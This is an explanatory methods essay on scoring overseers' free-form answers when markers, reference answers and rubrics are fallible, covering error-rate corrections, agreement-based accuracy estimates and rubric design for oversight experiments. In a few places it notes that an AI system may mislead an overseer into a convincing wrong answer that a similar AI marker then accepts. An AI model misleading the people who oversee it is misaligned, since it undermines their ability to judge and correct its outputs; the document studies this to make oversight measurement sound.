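A matcher with only 1.7 billion parameters reached a π of 0.97. DeepSeek v3, with 671 billion parameters, reached 0.72 when it marked the answers without a reference and 0.98 with one. Scores from the multiple-choice version of the same problems reached 0.26, mostly because the model being tested picked the right option for problems it couldn't solve without the options. In another variant, the model had to judge separately whether each option was correct. Its accuracy was about 50%, close to the 52% from matching,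 but the variant's π was 0.43 because the two methods disagreed about which answers were right.

No program can settle whether an answer in ordinary language matches the reference answer, so two of the researchers graded about 800 answers per test by hand for MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. Small models that compared answers with a reference, such as Qwen3-4B, agreed with a human grader almost as well as the human graders agreed with each other. Models that graded without a reference did worse, and for two strong ones, DeepSeek v3 and o4-mini, more than 80% of the errors came from accepting wrong answers.

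This is good evidence that s and t can be high, but it is little evidence about e and c. The graders could judge such specialized answers only against the reference, so a wrong reference would make their verdicts wrong in the same way as the matcher's. They also kept only questions that both considered specific enough to answer without options and that had a single correct answer. That left 493 of the 800 MMLU-Pro questions, which a language model had already screened, and 126 of the 198 GPQA-Diamond questions.

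The filter brings coverage close to 1, but Chandak and colleagues report that it removed more than half of the data and shifted the rest towards science and engineering, where answers are often numbers. Researchers who used the same filter in an oversight experiment could trust the matches more, but they would be measuring overseers on the questions that least need a free-form answer.

### When the reference is wrong

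FrontierMath is a collection of very hard mathematics problems from Epoch AI, a research organization that has expert mathematicians review every problem. From second reviews of a random subsample, Epoch AI estimated that about 1 in 20 problems had errors. But Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) reports that a June 2026 update addressed errors in 42% of the problems, correcting 135 and removing 12, which left 338.

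The 42% is not an estimate of 1 − e, because the errors can include ambiguities in the question, and Epoch AI does not say how many reference answers were wrong. The figure is some evidence that a second expert who reads a problem may miss much of what is wrong with it. Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, a repost of Epoch AI's announcements, reports that the corrections raised scores and left the ranking of models broadly the same. The formula predicts roughly this result if reference errors cause a similar share of each model's correct answers to be marked wrong.

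Errors in reference answers can also favor overseers who make the same errors. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026) examines RuleArena Tax, a test in which models calculate taxes from written rules. Under one rule, a certain amount cannot fall below zero, but the program that generated the reference answers omitted this rule. Restoring it changed 27 of 300 reference answers. On those questions, an overseer who followed the rules lost the mark, which could go instead to one who forgot the omitted rule.

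A further complication arises when the marker is a language model that knows the subject. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) replaced correct reference answers with wrong ones and told the marker to follow the reference it was given. Half of the answers it marked agreed with the reference. GPT-4o marked 98.5% of answers to a set of science questions correctly with the original references, but only 49.8% with random replacements of the same type, which is no better than chance. Markers often rejected answers that matched the replacement.

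When Lee and colleagues chose a replacement that agreed with the marker's existing knowledge, the effect almost disappeared. The markers could evidently follow the instructions but gave more weight to their existing knowledge. Random replacements are also an extreme test, since the replacement answer to a question about goalkeepers can be someone who never played football. With plausible wrong answers, which are more like an expert's mistakes, GPT-4o's accuracy fell only to 77.1%. GPT-5 was much less affected, dropping from 97.6% to 95.3% even with random replacements.

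A marker that ignores a wrong reference is a bad matcher, but it may give the overseer a fairer score. However, s and t then depend on whether the reference is right, which the formula does not allow for. In the worked example, suppose that whenever the reference is wrong, the marker uses its own knowledge and accepts half of the correct answers and 2% of the wrong ones. The apparent score rises from 0.628 to 0.661. The formula then corrects it to 0.845, because it adds back correct answers that the marker had already accepted.

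### When the reference leaves out correct answers

*When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (Feng, Zhang and Chen, 2026) studied short factual questions, many of them trivia. A language model that graded 624 answers using only the list of reference answers rejected 66 correct answers and accepted 5 wrong ones. Most of these rejections happened because the references were incomplete. Word-for-word matching was stricter still, and in one part of the data it rejected 48 of 115 correct answers and accepted none of the 26 wrong ones.

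They then took 998 new answers from a public collection and had people label 400 of them. These annotators saw the question and the answer but no reference, and looked up the facts themselves. By their labels, the marker rejected 19.8% of the correct answers and accepted 2.7% of the wrong ones. The whole procedure therefore has a sensitivity of about 0.80 and a specificity of about 0.97, close to the 0.77 and 0.95 of the worked example. The sample was deliberately chosen to mix answers labeled correct and incorrect in the collection, so the rates may differ for a typical set of answers.

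Chandak and colleagues' graders measured how well a marker compares two answers, while Feng and colleagues' annotators measured how well the procedure finds correct ones. With the second kind of label, e, c and r don't need to be estimated separately, because the two error rates already include their effects. These labels also take more work to produce, because someone has to establish the facts. An encyclopedia is usually enough for trivia, but the questions in an oversight experiment may require another expert, who can also be wrong.

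Feng and colleagues' remedy is to accept any answer that matches the reference and check only the rest. For those, their marker searches Wikipedia using only the question, so that the answer can't influence the results, and then checks the answer against a short note on the facts. Strict errors fell from 19.8% to 8.2%, but lenient errors rose from 2.7% to 7.3%. Plain matching was still more accurate on answers that the collection had labeled correct. The extra check helps when references are incomplete or out of date, but otherwise adds errors.

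An experimenter can also supply several reference answers for each question, as Chandak and colleagues suggest. More correct answers will then match a reference, but the marker will also have more chances to accept an answer by mistake. If it wrongly accepts 2% of non-equivalent answer-reference pairs and its errors are independent, it will wrongly accept about 18% of answers that match none of ten references.

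### Answers that match in part

*How Correct Is Your Answer?* (Yotkova, Kastreva and colleagues, 2026) sorts answers into eight classes, rather than just equivalent or not equivalent. An answer can repeat the reference exactly or put it in other words. If the question asks for three cities in Europe, an alternative correct answer names three different cities from the reference, and a partial answer names only two. An over-inclusive answer adds extra material, and is valid if that material is true (say, where each city lies) and invalid if it is false (say, a fourth city that is in Asia). The remaining classes are for answers that contradict the reference or the question, and for other mistakes.

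They rank these classes by quality, placing partial answers below valid over-inclusive ones and above invalid ones, but accept that some uses may call for a different order. A language model helped label 8,827 examples. People relabeled 1,638 of them, and the two sets of labels agreed well (Cohen's κ, a measure of agreement beyond chance, was 0.78).

Yotkova and colleagues also built an automatic score. It turns each question and answer into a statement, then estimates how far that statement and the reference statement imply each other. It scored the exact answer above the invalid one in 98% of pairs. It scored valid over-inclusive answers above invalid ones in only 69% of pairs, the lowest of the comparisons they report. A reference that lists three cities contains nothing about where a fourth one is, so a method given only the reference has to guess or bring in outside knowledge.

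Markers in other studies also have trouble with answers that contain more than the reference. *RUMBA* (2026), a Russian benchmark of memory about users, classified the errors of two language-model markers by hand. In 32 of 77 errors, one marker had called a correct or over-informative answer incomplete. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), which used Korean legal questions, the marker likewise tended to reject answers more specific than a brief official reference. It also accepted generic answers that left out a necessary detail, such as which ministry was responsible.

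An experimenter who wants a yes-or-no score has to decide which answers count as a match, and s and t depend on that choice. If the marker accepts every answer that contains the reference answer, an overseer can gain marks by listing several possibilities. Chandak and colleagues name this risk but did not test for it. If the marker accepts only answers with nothing extra, thorough overseers lose marks. The people who supply gold labels have to apply the same rule as the marker, or the correction will count a difference in standards as an error.

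### Rogan-Gladen applied to equivalence judgments

The Rogan-Gladen estimator needs only a large set of yes-or-no verdicts and a small set of gold labels, so it also works for verdicts about pairs. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, used it to compare AI and human reviews of 82 papers from *Nature* and related journals. They split the reviews into single criticisms and called two criticisms similar if they made the same complaint about the same part of the paper. There were 65,704 pairs, so they had GPT-5.4 judge them and labeled 164 pairs by hand to measure its error rates. GPT-5.4 had a sensitivity of 0.871 and a specificity of 0.968.

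After correction, two human reviewers' criticisms were similar in 3.4% of pairs and two AI reviewers' in 20.9%. Working backwards through the estimator, the marker must have reported roughly 6.0% and 20.7%. The correction nearly halves the human figure because true positives are rare, as in the HIV example, but it hardly changes the AI figure.

The human figure therefore depends on very few labels. The published rates imply that the marker wrongly accepted 3 of about 94 dissimilar pairs. With 4 such errors, the corrected human overlap would have been about 2.2%, and with 2 it would have been 4.6%. The AI figure would have stayed between 20% and 22%. Kim and colleagues include this uncertainty in their intervals, and their finding that AI reviewers resemble each other more than human reviewers do holds in either case.

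Their correction stops at the share of similar pairs because they wanted to measure overlap. For an overseer's accuracy, that share corresponds to the 0.654 in the worked example, not yet the 0.80. The gap can be very wide in open-ended work. A second human reviewer raised only 25.8% of the criticisms in a given human review, so one expert's list covers little of what an expert might reasonably say.

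Of the AI reviewers' criticisms, 26% had no counterpart in any human review. Scientists in the relevant fields judged 82% of these correct, compared with 84% of those with a counterpart, so counting unmatched criticisms as errors would be wrong most of the time. The small difference between 82% and 84% is harder to interpret because the matched group may contain many criticisms that don't belong there. Each AI criticism was compared with about 25 human ones. With a false-match rate of 3.2% per pair and independent errors, 56% of criticisms with no real counterpart would be matched to at least one human criticism. The estimator can correct a proportion for false matches but can't identify which matches are false.

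### When it is easier to check the answer directly

Matching is usually easier than checking because the marker doesn't have to solve the problem. Chandak and colleagues give a counterexample in which the task is to draw a network with a given shortest distance between two points. A program can quickly measure the distance in any proposed network, but to match the network with a reference it would have to decide whether the two have the same structure, a problem called graph isomorphism. They describe this problem as NP-hard, which is unproven, though there is no known fast method that works for all networks.

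Coverage would also be low, as in the logic puzzle, because many networks have the right distance. Chandak and colleagues also say that matching does not suit theorem proving, coding, translation or summarization.

The Youden index can help in choosing between matching answers to an expert's and checking them directly. In the worked example, matching has an index of 0.725. A marker that checks answers directly, with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.85, has an index of 0.75. Direct checking would therefore shrink the differences between overseers' scores slightly less, even though the marker makes more mistakes in checking than the matcher makes in matching. If e and c were both 0.98, the index for matching would rise to about 0.89, and direct checking would have to be very accurate to do as well.

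On hard questions, though, checking answers directly, without a reference, tends to produce the error that matters most for oversight. The models that marked this way erred mainly by accepting wrong answers, and an overseer misled by an AI system may well submit a wrong answer that is convincing. If the marker is a similar system, it may accept that answer. A reference written before the experiment, even if it is wrong, can't be influenced by the overseer's answer.

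### Do the error rates stay the same?

These corrections all assume that s and t are the same for every group of answers. People who work with an AI system are likely to write longer answers than people who work alone, and perhaps in a different style, so the assumption may not hold if markers treat long and short answers differently.

*NeuroState-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, reports that an automatic matcher rejected correct answers. Two annotators checked a sample of its verdicts. They confirmed all 97 acceptances, but judged 45 of the 96 rejected answers correct and 15 unclear. Excluding the unclear cases, the matcher was right on 86% of concise answers and 65% of verbose ones.

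Such a gap can reverse a result. Suppose an unaided overseer has an accuracy of 0.60 and writes short answers, for which s is 0.95. AI assistance raises accuracy to 0.70, but the answers get longer and s falls to 0.80. With everything else as in the worked example, the unaided overseer scores 0.483 and the assisted one 0.469.

Rule-based methods can be even more sensitive to the source of the answer. Many of them look for the final answer with a fixed text pattern, which sometimes fails to find one. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports a failure rate on GPQA of 25.2% for an 8-billion-parameter Llama-3 model and 1.1% for a Falcon-3 model of about the same size. A difference between the two models' scores would partly reflect how they format their answers.

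Language-model markers seem to do better. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025) compared seven ways of scoring answers and checked them against human labels on 450 answers. Scores based on shared words or numerical similarity often depended on answer length. Scores from language-model markers depended on length least and agreed most with the human labels.

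Santilli and colleagues studied methods for estimating a model's uncertainty, some of which are also influenced by answer length. They proved that scoring errors unrelated to a method's estimates only add noise and pull its results towards chance, but errors that share a cause with the estimates can make one method look better than another. The same reasoning applies to overseers when AI assistance changes both their accuracy and the style of their answers.

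Length is the easiest trait to measure, but Santilli and colleagues suggest that vocabulary and writing style could have similar effects, which are harder to detect. Experimenters can measure s and t separately in each group. They can also ask every overseer to write a short final answer separately from the explanation, and have the marker read only that answer. *NeuroState-Bench* tried a similar structured format in a rerun. Separating the answer works for a date or a diagnosis, but many open-ended questions have no short answer that can be separated from the explanation.

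## Can the correct answer be inferred from agreement between free-form answers?

Matching requires a reference answer that the experimenter trusts, and hard questions may not have one. Suppose several experts and overseers each answer in their own words. Any of them could be wrong, and the experimenter can see only which answers are equivalent.

Take two people who are each right 70% of the time and err independently. Both are right on 49% of questions and both are wrong on 9%. With two options, people who are both wrong have to give the same answer, so an answer they agree on is correct with probability 0.49 / (0.49 + 0.09) = 0.845. In free text, two wrong answers agree only if they collide. If two correct answers are always equivalent, the probability is

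P(correct | agree) = a² / (a² + r(1 − a)²),

where a is each person's accuracy and r is the collision rate.

| Collision rate | Accuracy 0.7 | Accuracy 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (two options) | 0.845 | 0.308 |
| 0.6 | 0.901 | 0.426 |
| 0.05 | 0.991 | 0.899 |

Even people who are usually wrong tend to be right when they agree, provided they make different mistakes. If many of them make the same mistake, an answer that two of them agree on is more likely to be wrong than right.

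### Accuracy without a reference

An experimenter can also estimate accuracy from agreement. If two people each have accuracy a and their wrong answers never match, they agree at a rate of g = a², so their accuracy is √g. If two wrong answers match 5% of the time, two people with an accuracy of 0.7 agree on 49.45% of questions, and the square root gives an estimate of 0.703.

With two options, an agreement rate of 0.58 between two people fits an accuracy of 0.7 and an accuracy of 0.3 equally well. Hui and Walter had to resolve this ambiguity with an assumption. It disappears in free text when wrong answers rarely match, because two people with an accuracy of 0.3 would then agree on only 11% of questions.

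Three people are enough if their accuracies differ. Suppose the first two agree on 56% of questions, the first and third on 48%, and the second and third on 42%. If wrong answers never match, each rate is the product of two accuracies, so the first person's accuracy is √(0.56 × 0.48 / 0.42) = 0.8. The second and third people's accuracies are 0.7 and 0.6.

Low coverage biases these estimates downwards. If two correct answers are equivalent only 80% of the time, agreement in the original example falls to 0.397 and its square root to 0.63. But an agreed answer is still correct with probability 0.989. When a question has several correct answers, disagreement is weaker evidence of an error, but agreement remains almost as informative.

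Shared difficulty makes the estimates too high, as it did in the correction for a fallible key. If both people are always right on half of the questions and right 40% of the time on the rest, the square root is 0.77, but their overall accuracy is 0.7. To avoid this error, a model has to allow for difficulty as well as popular mistakes.

### A model with popular mistakes

Lin, Mausam and Weld (2012), in *Crowdsourcing Control*, built such a model for crowdsourcing, where a requester pays many people online to answer the same question. Earlier models for weighing workers' answers needed a list of options, so requesters with open questions usually took the most common answer. Theirs lets workers give any answer but assumes that exactly one is correct.

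Each question has a difficulty d between 0 and 1, and each worker has an error parameter γ, which is zero for someone who never errs. The probability that the worker is right is

a = (1 − d)^γ.

On a question of difficulty 0.5, a worker with γ = 1 is right half the time and a worker with γ = 2 is right a quarter of the time. Accuracy can fall to zero in this model, whereas in the two-option model that Lin and colleagues started from, it can't fall below 0.5 because guessing is right half the time.

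Wrong answers follow a Chinese restaurant process, named after an imaginary restaurant where each new customer either joins an occupied table or starts a new one. The more people sit at a table, the more likely the next customer is to join it. Each table stands for one wrong answer. If workers have given N wrong answers so far, and f of those are the same answer y, then the next worker who is wrong gives

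- answer y with probability f / (N + θ),
- a new wrong answer with probability θ / (N + θ).

The parameter θ is low when a question tends to lead to a particular mistake. The collision rate, which is the probability that any two wrong answers match, equals 1 / (1 + θ). A collision rate of 0.05 therefore means θ = 19, and a rate of 0.6 means θ ≈ 0.67.

The correct answer may also be one that nobody has given yet. For a question of difficulty d with i answers so far, Lin and colleagues give this possibility a prior probability of dⁱ and divide the rest equally among the distinct answers seen. For workers with γ = 1, dⁱ is exactly the probability that all i of them are wrong. Since the difficulty is unknown, the calculation averages over its possible values, giving higher values more weight when the answers are more varied. This weighting is plausible but not derived, and it counts the variety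 of answers twice because the likelihood already depends on it.

Suppose three workers with γ = 1 answer 215, 43 and 43 to a question of difficulty 0.5, and θ = 1. There are three possibilities:

- If 43 is correct, one worker was wrong and two were right, which has probability 0.5³ = 0.125.
- If 215 is correct, two workers were wrong and the second of them repeated the first one's mistake, which has probability 0.5³ × 1/2 = 0.0625.
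- If neither is correct, all three were wrong, the second avoided the first's mistake and the third repeated the second's, which has probability 0.5³ × 1/2 × 1/3 = 0.021.

The prior probabilities are 0.4375 for each number and 0.125 for neither. Multiplying and rescaling gives probabilities of 65% for 43, 32% for 215 and 3% for neither. But if earlier questions had shown the first worker to be good (γ = 0.25) and the other two poor (γ = 2), the probability of 215 would be 94%.

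A similar case arose in the experiments, where one question asked for the largest odd factor of 860, which is 215. A tempting mistake is 43, the largest prime factor. Of the first seven workers, four answered 43 and two answered 215, so a majority vote among them was wrong. Lin and colleagues' program, LazySusan, requests answers one at a time until another is no longer worth its cost. It had rated the first three workers who said 43 as worse than the first two who said 215, so it kept requesting answers. After 14 answers, six for 215 and five for 43, it chose 215.

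On 134 mathematics questions at the level of the SAT, a US college admissions test, LazySusan made one error (99.25% accuracy) and majority voting made six (95.52%). Both used a little over five answers per question. In another experiment, workers did 200 tasks in which they had to find the area of a triangle drawn on a grid and round it down, and many were off by one. An algorithm that jointly estimated difficulty, worker error and θ from five answers per task was 65.5% accurate, and majority voting was 54.1% accurate.

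This is good evidence that weighting workers helps. But every answer was a whole number, so nobody had to judge whether two answers were equivalent. LazySusan also updates workers' ratings using its own chosen answer, so if a popular mistake wins, workers who avoided it will count for less on later questions.

### When the popular answer is wrong

Lin and colleagues prove that for equally good workers with accuracy a, the first wrong answer to appear becomes likelier than the correct one exactly when

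θ < (1 − 2a) / a.

On average, the first wrong answer makes up a share 1 / (1 + θ) of all wrong answers, so the next worker gives it with probability (1 − a) / (1 + θ). The condition follows from requiring this probability to exceed a. For a = 0.4, the threshold is θ = 0.5, which corresponds to a collision rate of two thirds. If workers are right at least half the time, the condition cannot hold.

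Collecting more answers doesn't help in this situation. In simulations of hard questions with a low θ, LazySusan's confidence in the wrong answer rose as it received more responses. A hard question with one common wrong answer produces the same pattern of answers as an easy question, so no method that uses only the answers can tell them apart.

Lin and colleagues report that their workers generally did not behave this way. But the model assumes that workers don't collaborate, which is doubtful for overseers who consult the same AI system. Two overseers who always adopt the system's answer will agree on every question, so estimating their accuracy as the square root of their agreement will give 1, however often the system is wrong.

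The same threshold appears in a simpler method, which rates each person by their average similarity to everyone else. Meir, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Online Crowdsourcing with Complex Annotations*, build on the result that, under a wide range of assumptions about errors, expected average similarity is a linear function of accuracy. For equivalence judgments with full coverage and independent errors, the line is

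average agreement = r(1 − ā) + [ā − r(1 − ā)] × a,

where ā is the average accuracy of the others. With ā = 0.7 and r = 0.05, the slope is 0.685, so a person who is ten points more accurate agrees with the others about seven points more often. The slope turns negative when r exceeds ā / (1 − ā), which is Lin and colleagues' condition written in terms of the collision rate. Beyond that point the most accurate people agree with the others least.

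Meir and colleagues don't need to know r, because they fit the line to a small number of audited answers that they treat as true. The line has only a slope and an intercept, so even a few audits help a lot in estimating it. In an oversight experiment, auditing could also reveal a negative slope, which can't be detected from agreement alone.

None of these methods works well when a question has several correct answers. Lin and colleagues give the example of a company director with two mobile phones. If half the workers give one number and half give the other, all of them are right, but the model has to treat one number as a popular mistake, so the group appears to be right only half the time. The survey *Quality Control in Open-Ended Crowdsourcing* (Chai, Sun and Zhang, 2024) lists multiple acceptable answers and workers who give incomplete answers among the field's main difficulties.

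### Distances instead of matches

People who translate a paragraph or describe a picture almost never give the same answer, so there may be no matches to count. *A General Model for Aggregating Annotations* (Braylan, Marabella and colleagues, 2023) replaces "same or different" with a distance, a number that is zero for identical answers and grows as they diverge. The experimenter chooses a distance measure that suits the task, and the method uses only the distances between answers to the same question.

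The simplest rule selects the answer with the smallest average distance to the others. Braylan and colleagues give an example with three English translations of an Urdu sentence. One says that Hamas and Israel should "make peace", another says they should "reconcile", and the third is garbled. The two good translations are 0.43 apart, and the garbled one is 0.86 from "make peace" and 0.88 from "reconcile". The average distances are 0.646 for "make peace", 0.655 for "reconcile" and 0.867 for the garbled translation, so the rule narrowly selects "make peace". If the distance is zero between equivalent answers and one between all others, the rule selects the most common answer, as a majority vote does.

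Another rule rates each person by the average distance between their answers and everyone else's over the whole data set. For each question, it then always selects the answer of the best-rated person available.

Braylan and colleagues' main model, multidimensional annotation scaling, combines the two kinds of information. It represents each answer as a point in an abstract space, with the unknown best answer at the origin. If x(u) is the position of person u's answer to a question, the model assumes that

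- the measured distance between the answers of u and v is close to |x(u) − x(v)|,
- x(u) comes from a normal distribution around the origin, with a spread that depends on γ(u) × δ.

Here γ(u) is the person's general tendency to err and δ is the difficulty of the question. Fitting the model estimates all the positions, γs and δs at once. Answers move towards the origin if they lie close together or come from people with a small γ. The model selects the answer nearest the origin. A variant that assumes one of the submitted answers is exactly right usually did worse on real data.

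The real data included about ten English translations of each of 450 Japanese sentences, mostly by native speakers of Japanese, and passages that workers had highlighted in medical abstracts. Across their data sets, Braylan and colleagues found that the general approach matched or beat models designed for a single task. For translations, however, they used the same word-overlap score, GLEU, both as the distance between answers and to grade the selected answer against an existing translation. This gives an advantage to a method that selects for word overlap, so the comparison can't show how well the method selects for meaning.

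In simulations by Braylan and colleagues, the benefit of weighting workers by estimated reliability depended on the mix of workers. In a task of marking points on human figures, with at least five workers per item, weighting raised the average score from 0.70 to 0.86 when ability varied widely, but left it at 0.42 when most workers were poor. They concluded that a high proportion of inaccurate workers interferes with the model even when there are many possible answers, although errors might be expected to scatter and do less harm in that case. Their results on this are mixed. In a ranking task with five or more workers, the model's reliability estimates correlated more strongly with the true values when most workers were poor (0.91) than when most were good (0.72), but weighting barely improved the selected answers when most were poor.

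The choice of distance measure determines which differences between answers count as errors. By word overlap, "the drug is safe in pregnancy" is much closer to its contradiction, "the drug is not safe in pregnancy", than to its paraphrase, "pregnant women can take it". A common alternative is to compare embeddings, which are lists of numbers meant to capture each answer's meaning. But Chai and colleagues point out that different embedding methods pick up different aspects of a text, so the choice of method can change which answer wins.

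Choosing the answer with the smallest average distance to the others can also favor vague answers. Suppose two overseers propose one good plan and two others propose a different good plan. Answers within a pair are 0.2 apart, and answers from different pairs are 0.9 apart. A fifth overseer gives a vague answer that is 0.5 from all of them. Each good plan has an average distance of 0.625, so the vague answer is chosen with an average of 0.5. Braylan and colleagues assume a single best answer and advise against aggregation when many different answers are equally valid.

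### Grouping answers by meaning

For questions with a definite answer, the experimenter can keep the yes-or-no judgment of whether two answers are equivalent and count how many people gave each answer. Counting requires sorting equivalent answers into groups, but the judgments may be inconsistent with one another.

Three people are asked when a power cut began, and they answer 2:00, 2:05 and 2:10. A marker who tolerates a difference of five minutes accepts 2:00 and 2:05 as equivalent, and also 2:05 and 2:10, but not 2:00 and 2:10. Strict equivalence is transitive, so if A is equivalent to B and B to C, then A is equivalent to C, but a marker's judgments can break this rule, as they do here.

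Suppose two more people answer 3:00. If the experimenter links every equivalent pair, the three early answers (2:00, 2:05 and 2:10) form one group and win by three to two. If every pair within a group has to be equivalent, no group has more than two members and the vote is tied. Under a third rule, the experimenter takes the answers in order and compares each with the first member of each existing group. The early answers then end up together if 2:05 comes first, but 2:10 is separated if 2:00 comes first. The result can therefore depend on the order in which people answered.

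One way to limit the problem is to group two answers together only if each implies the other. True two-way implication is transitive, so any remaining inconsistencies come from the marker's mistakes. But this rule separates "a heart attack" from "a heart attack caused by a blocked artery", because only the longer answer implies the shorter one.

Manchingal, Nikolenko and Cuzzolin (2026), in *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty*, use a stricter rule. They fine-tune several versions of a language model and group answers only if every version judges them equivalent. This rule wrongly merges fewer answers but wrongly splits more. If five versions each recognized 95% of equivalent pairs and their errors were independent, they would unanimously recognize only 77%.

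Wrong splits and wrong merges both bias the accuracy estimate, but only wrong merges make agreement weaker evidence that an answer is correct. In the earlier example, the agreement rate was 0.4945 and the estimated accuracy 0.703. If the marker misses 10% of equivalences, agreement falls to 0.445 and the estimate to 0.667, but the probability that both answers in an apparently matching pair are correct stays at 0.991. If the marker instead merges 5% of the pairs that are not equivalent, agreement rises to 0.520 and the estimate to 0.721, while that probability falls to 0.943. At that rate, wrong merges produce over five times as many false agreements as cases where two people give the same wrong answer.

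### Evidence from repeated answers by one model

The best measurements of grouping errors come from research on semantic entropy, a way to estimate how uncertain a language model is. The researcher asks the model the same question many times, groups its answers by meaning, and computes

H = −Σ p log p,

where p is the share of answers in each group. With ten answers, H is zero if they all mean the same and 2.3 if they all differ. High values suggest that the model may be making up its answers.

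In *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025) checked the grouping step against a single human annotator. They collected 100 answers from GPT-4o-mini to each of 131 questions, such as "Name a continent on Earth", and the annotator sorted the answers by meaning. They then measured the share of answer pairs on which the annotator's groups agreed with automatic groups based on two-way implication.

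| Marker | Answers with several meanings | Answers with one meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| Smaller model trained to detect implication | 0.85 | 0.89 |

Where the annotator put all the answers in one group, a model could disagree only by wrongly splitting them. The language model therefore missed 20% of equivalences and the smaller model 11%. At those rates, the estimated accuracy in the running example would drop from 0.703 to 0.63 with the language model and 0.66 with the smaller model. Where the answers had several meanings, the disagreements include both wrong splits and wrong merges. The answers were short and the questions simple, and an expert's longer answers are probably harder to group.

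McCabe and colleagues also grouped answers by the distance between their embeddings, which requires a cut-off. For answers with several meanings, raising the cut-off from 0.05 to 0.15 lowered agreement with the annotator from 0.82 to 0.66.

Wrong splits also distort estimates of how many answers nobody has given yet. If n answers fall into k groups, and f of those groups contain only one answer, a standard estimate of the total number of possible groups is kn / (n − f). LazySusan's 14 answers to the factor question fell into five groups, three of them with only one answer, so the estimate is 5 × 14 / 11 = 6.4. If a marker had wrongly split three of the repeated answers into groups of their own, the estimate would be 8 × 14 / 8 = 14.

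Agreement between repeated answers contains information about correctness. Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, asked a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model 1,500 factual questions, 16 times each, and used the share of equivalent answers as a measure of confidence. A correct answer had a higher share than an incorrect one in about 82% of comparisons. The model's stated confidence was higher for the correct answer in 56% of comparisons, barely better than chance.

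The shares were poor estimates of the probability of being correct, though, with a typical error of about 25 percentage points. They were also inconsistent. When Matta and colleagues gave the model the answer to the first step of a two-step question, which should have made the rest easier, its confidence fell in 31% of cases. Their framework also assumes that all correct answers to a question form a single group. For "Name a continent on Earth", a model that chose evenly among the seven continents would have a confidence of one seventh in each answer, even though every answer was correct.

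## What errors enter when an answer is split into yes-or-no criteria?

A rubric is a list of requirements for an answer, called criteria, and the marker records each one as met or not met. One rubric for a question about how a refrigerator moves heat out of its interior has ten criteria, including that a compressor raises the vapor's pressure and that the refrigerant absorbs heat at the evaporator coils. An answer can meet them in any order and in any wording.

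Each verdict concerns a binary fact about the answer, so a marker's sensitivity and specificity for a criterion mean the same as they do in diagnostic testing. But an overseer's accuracy depends on whether the whole answer is correct, which the experimenter has to derive from the facts about individual criteria.

### How verdicts become a score

The strictest rule accepts an answer only if it meets every criterion. A looser rule sets a pass mark, such as seven criteria out of ten. A third gives each criterion a weight and adds up the weights of those that the answer meets. In the version that Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Autorubric*, built into a software framework, some weights can be negative, and

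score = (sum of the weights of all criteria met) / (sum of the positive weights),

with anything below 0 or above 1 cut off. Suppose a medical rubric gives 5 points for the right diagnosis, 3 for the right treatment and 2 for saying when to seek help, and deducts 4 for a dangerous dose. An answer with the right diagnosis and treatment but a dangerous dose scores (5 + 3 − 4) / 10 = 0.4.

HealthBench, OpenAI's test of chatbots on medical conversations, is one of two large benchmarks from 2025 that use weighted sums. Each criterion has a positive or negative point value (*OpenAIs HealthBench in Action*, 2025). *JADE* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that 262 physicians took 11 months to write HealthBench's 48,562 criteria. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) used these rubrics to mark 3,474 of Google's AI-written answers to health questions. The median answer had 12 criteria, and 30% of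 all criteria described content to avoid.

The other benchmark, *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), requires AI agents to replicate 20 machine-learning papers from scratch. Its rubrics contain 8,316 pass-or-fail criteria, about 416 per paper. Each rubric is a tree in which "the core contributions have been reproduced" branches into separate contributions, then into specific outcomes, until an expert could check each one in under 15 minutes. The marker judges only the criteria at the ends of the branches, and every higher node gets the weighted average of the nodes directly below it. A criterion with half the weight in a group worth a third of the total therefore counts for a sixth of the score.

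Neither score is an accuracy rate. A score of 0.6 does not mean there is a 60% chance the agent replicated the paper, so an experimenter who wants to count correct answers still has to choose a pass mark.

### Errors in the rubric itself

A marker cannot apply a criterion that the rubric lacks, as *The Coverage Selection Gap* (2026) points out. An answer about the refrigerator could make all ten required claims, falsely add that leaving the door open will cool the kitchen, and still get full marks because the rubric has no criterion for false additions. This omission can be serious in oversight experiments, since an AI system may mislead the overseer on a point that the rubric's writer did not think of.

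Writing rubrics carefully helps but takes a long time. Starace and colleagues wrote each rubric with one of the original researchers, which took several weeks per paper. A language model can produce a rubric in seconds, but the survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) collects evidence that such rubrics can do harm. In one study it cites, GPT-4o chose the better of two answers 55.6% of the time without a rubric and 42.9% of the time with one generated by a simple method. In another, on 1,147 difficult comparisons, replacing model-written rubrics with human ones improved accuracy by 27% on average.

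A rubric can also demand something that a correct answer doesn't need, as when one website specification lost a mark over the command-line version. This is the coverage problem again, although a rubric can allow more variety than a single reference answer. Lin, Liu and colleagues found fixed checklists too rigid for business questions, such as which certified suppliers of steel tumblers ship cheaply to the United States, because good reports can take different approaches. Their system uses a language model to add a second checklist based on the claims in each report. This catches errors that nobody foresaw, but it makes scores harder to compare because two overseers who answer the same question are scored against different checklists.

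The third fault is a criterion that people can read in more than one way. "Explains the risks of surgery" might mean the main risk or all of them. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analyzed 60,896 verdicts by 186 physicians on 34 widely shared HealthBench criteria. Each case paired one response with one criterion, and usually two physicians judged it. They disagreed on 22.5% of cases. Since 77% of all verdicts were "met", they would often have agreed by chance. Scott's π, the chance-corrected measure used earlier for matching, is only about 0.38.

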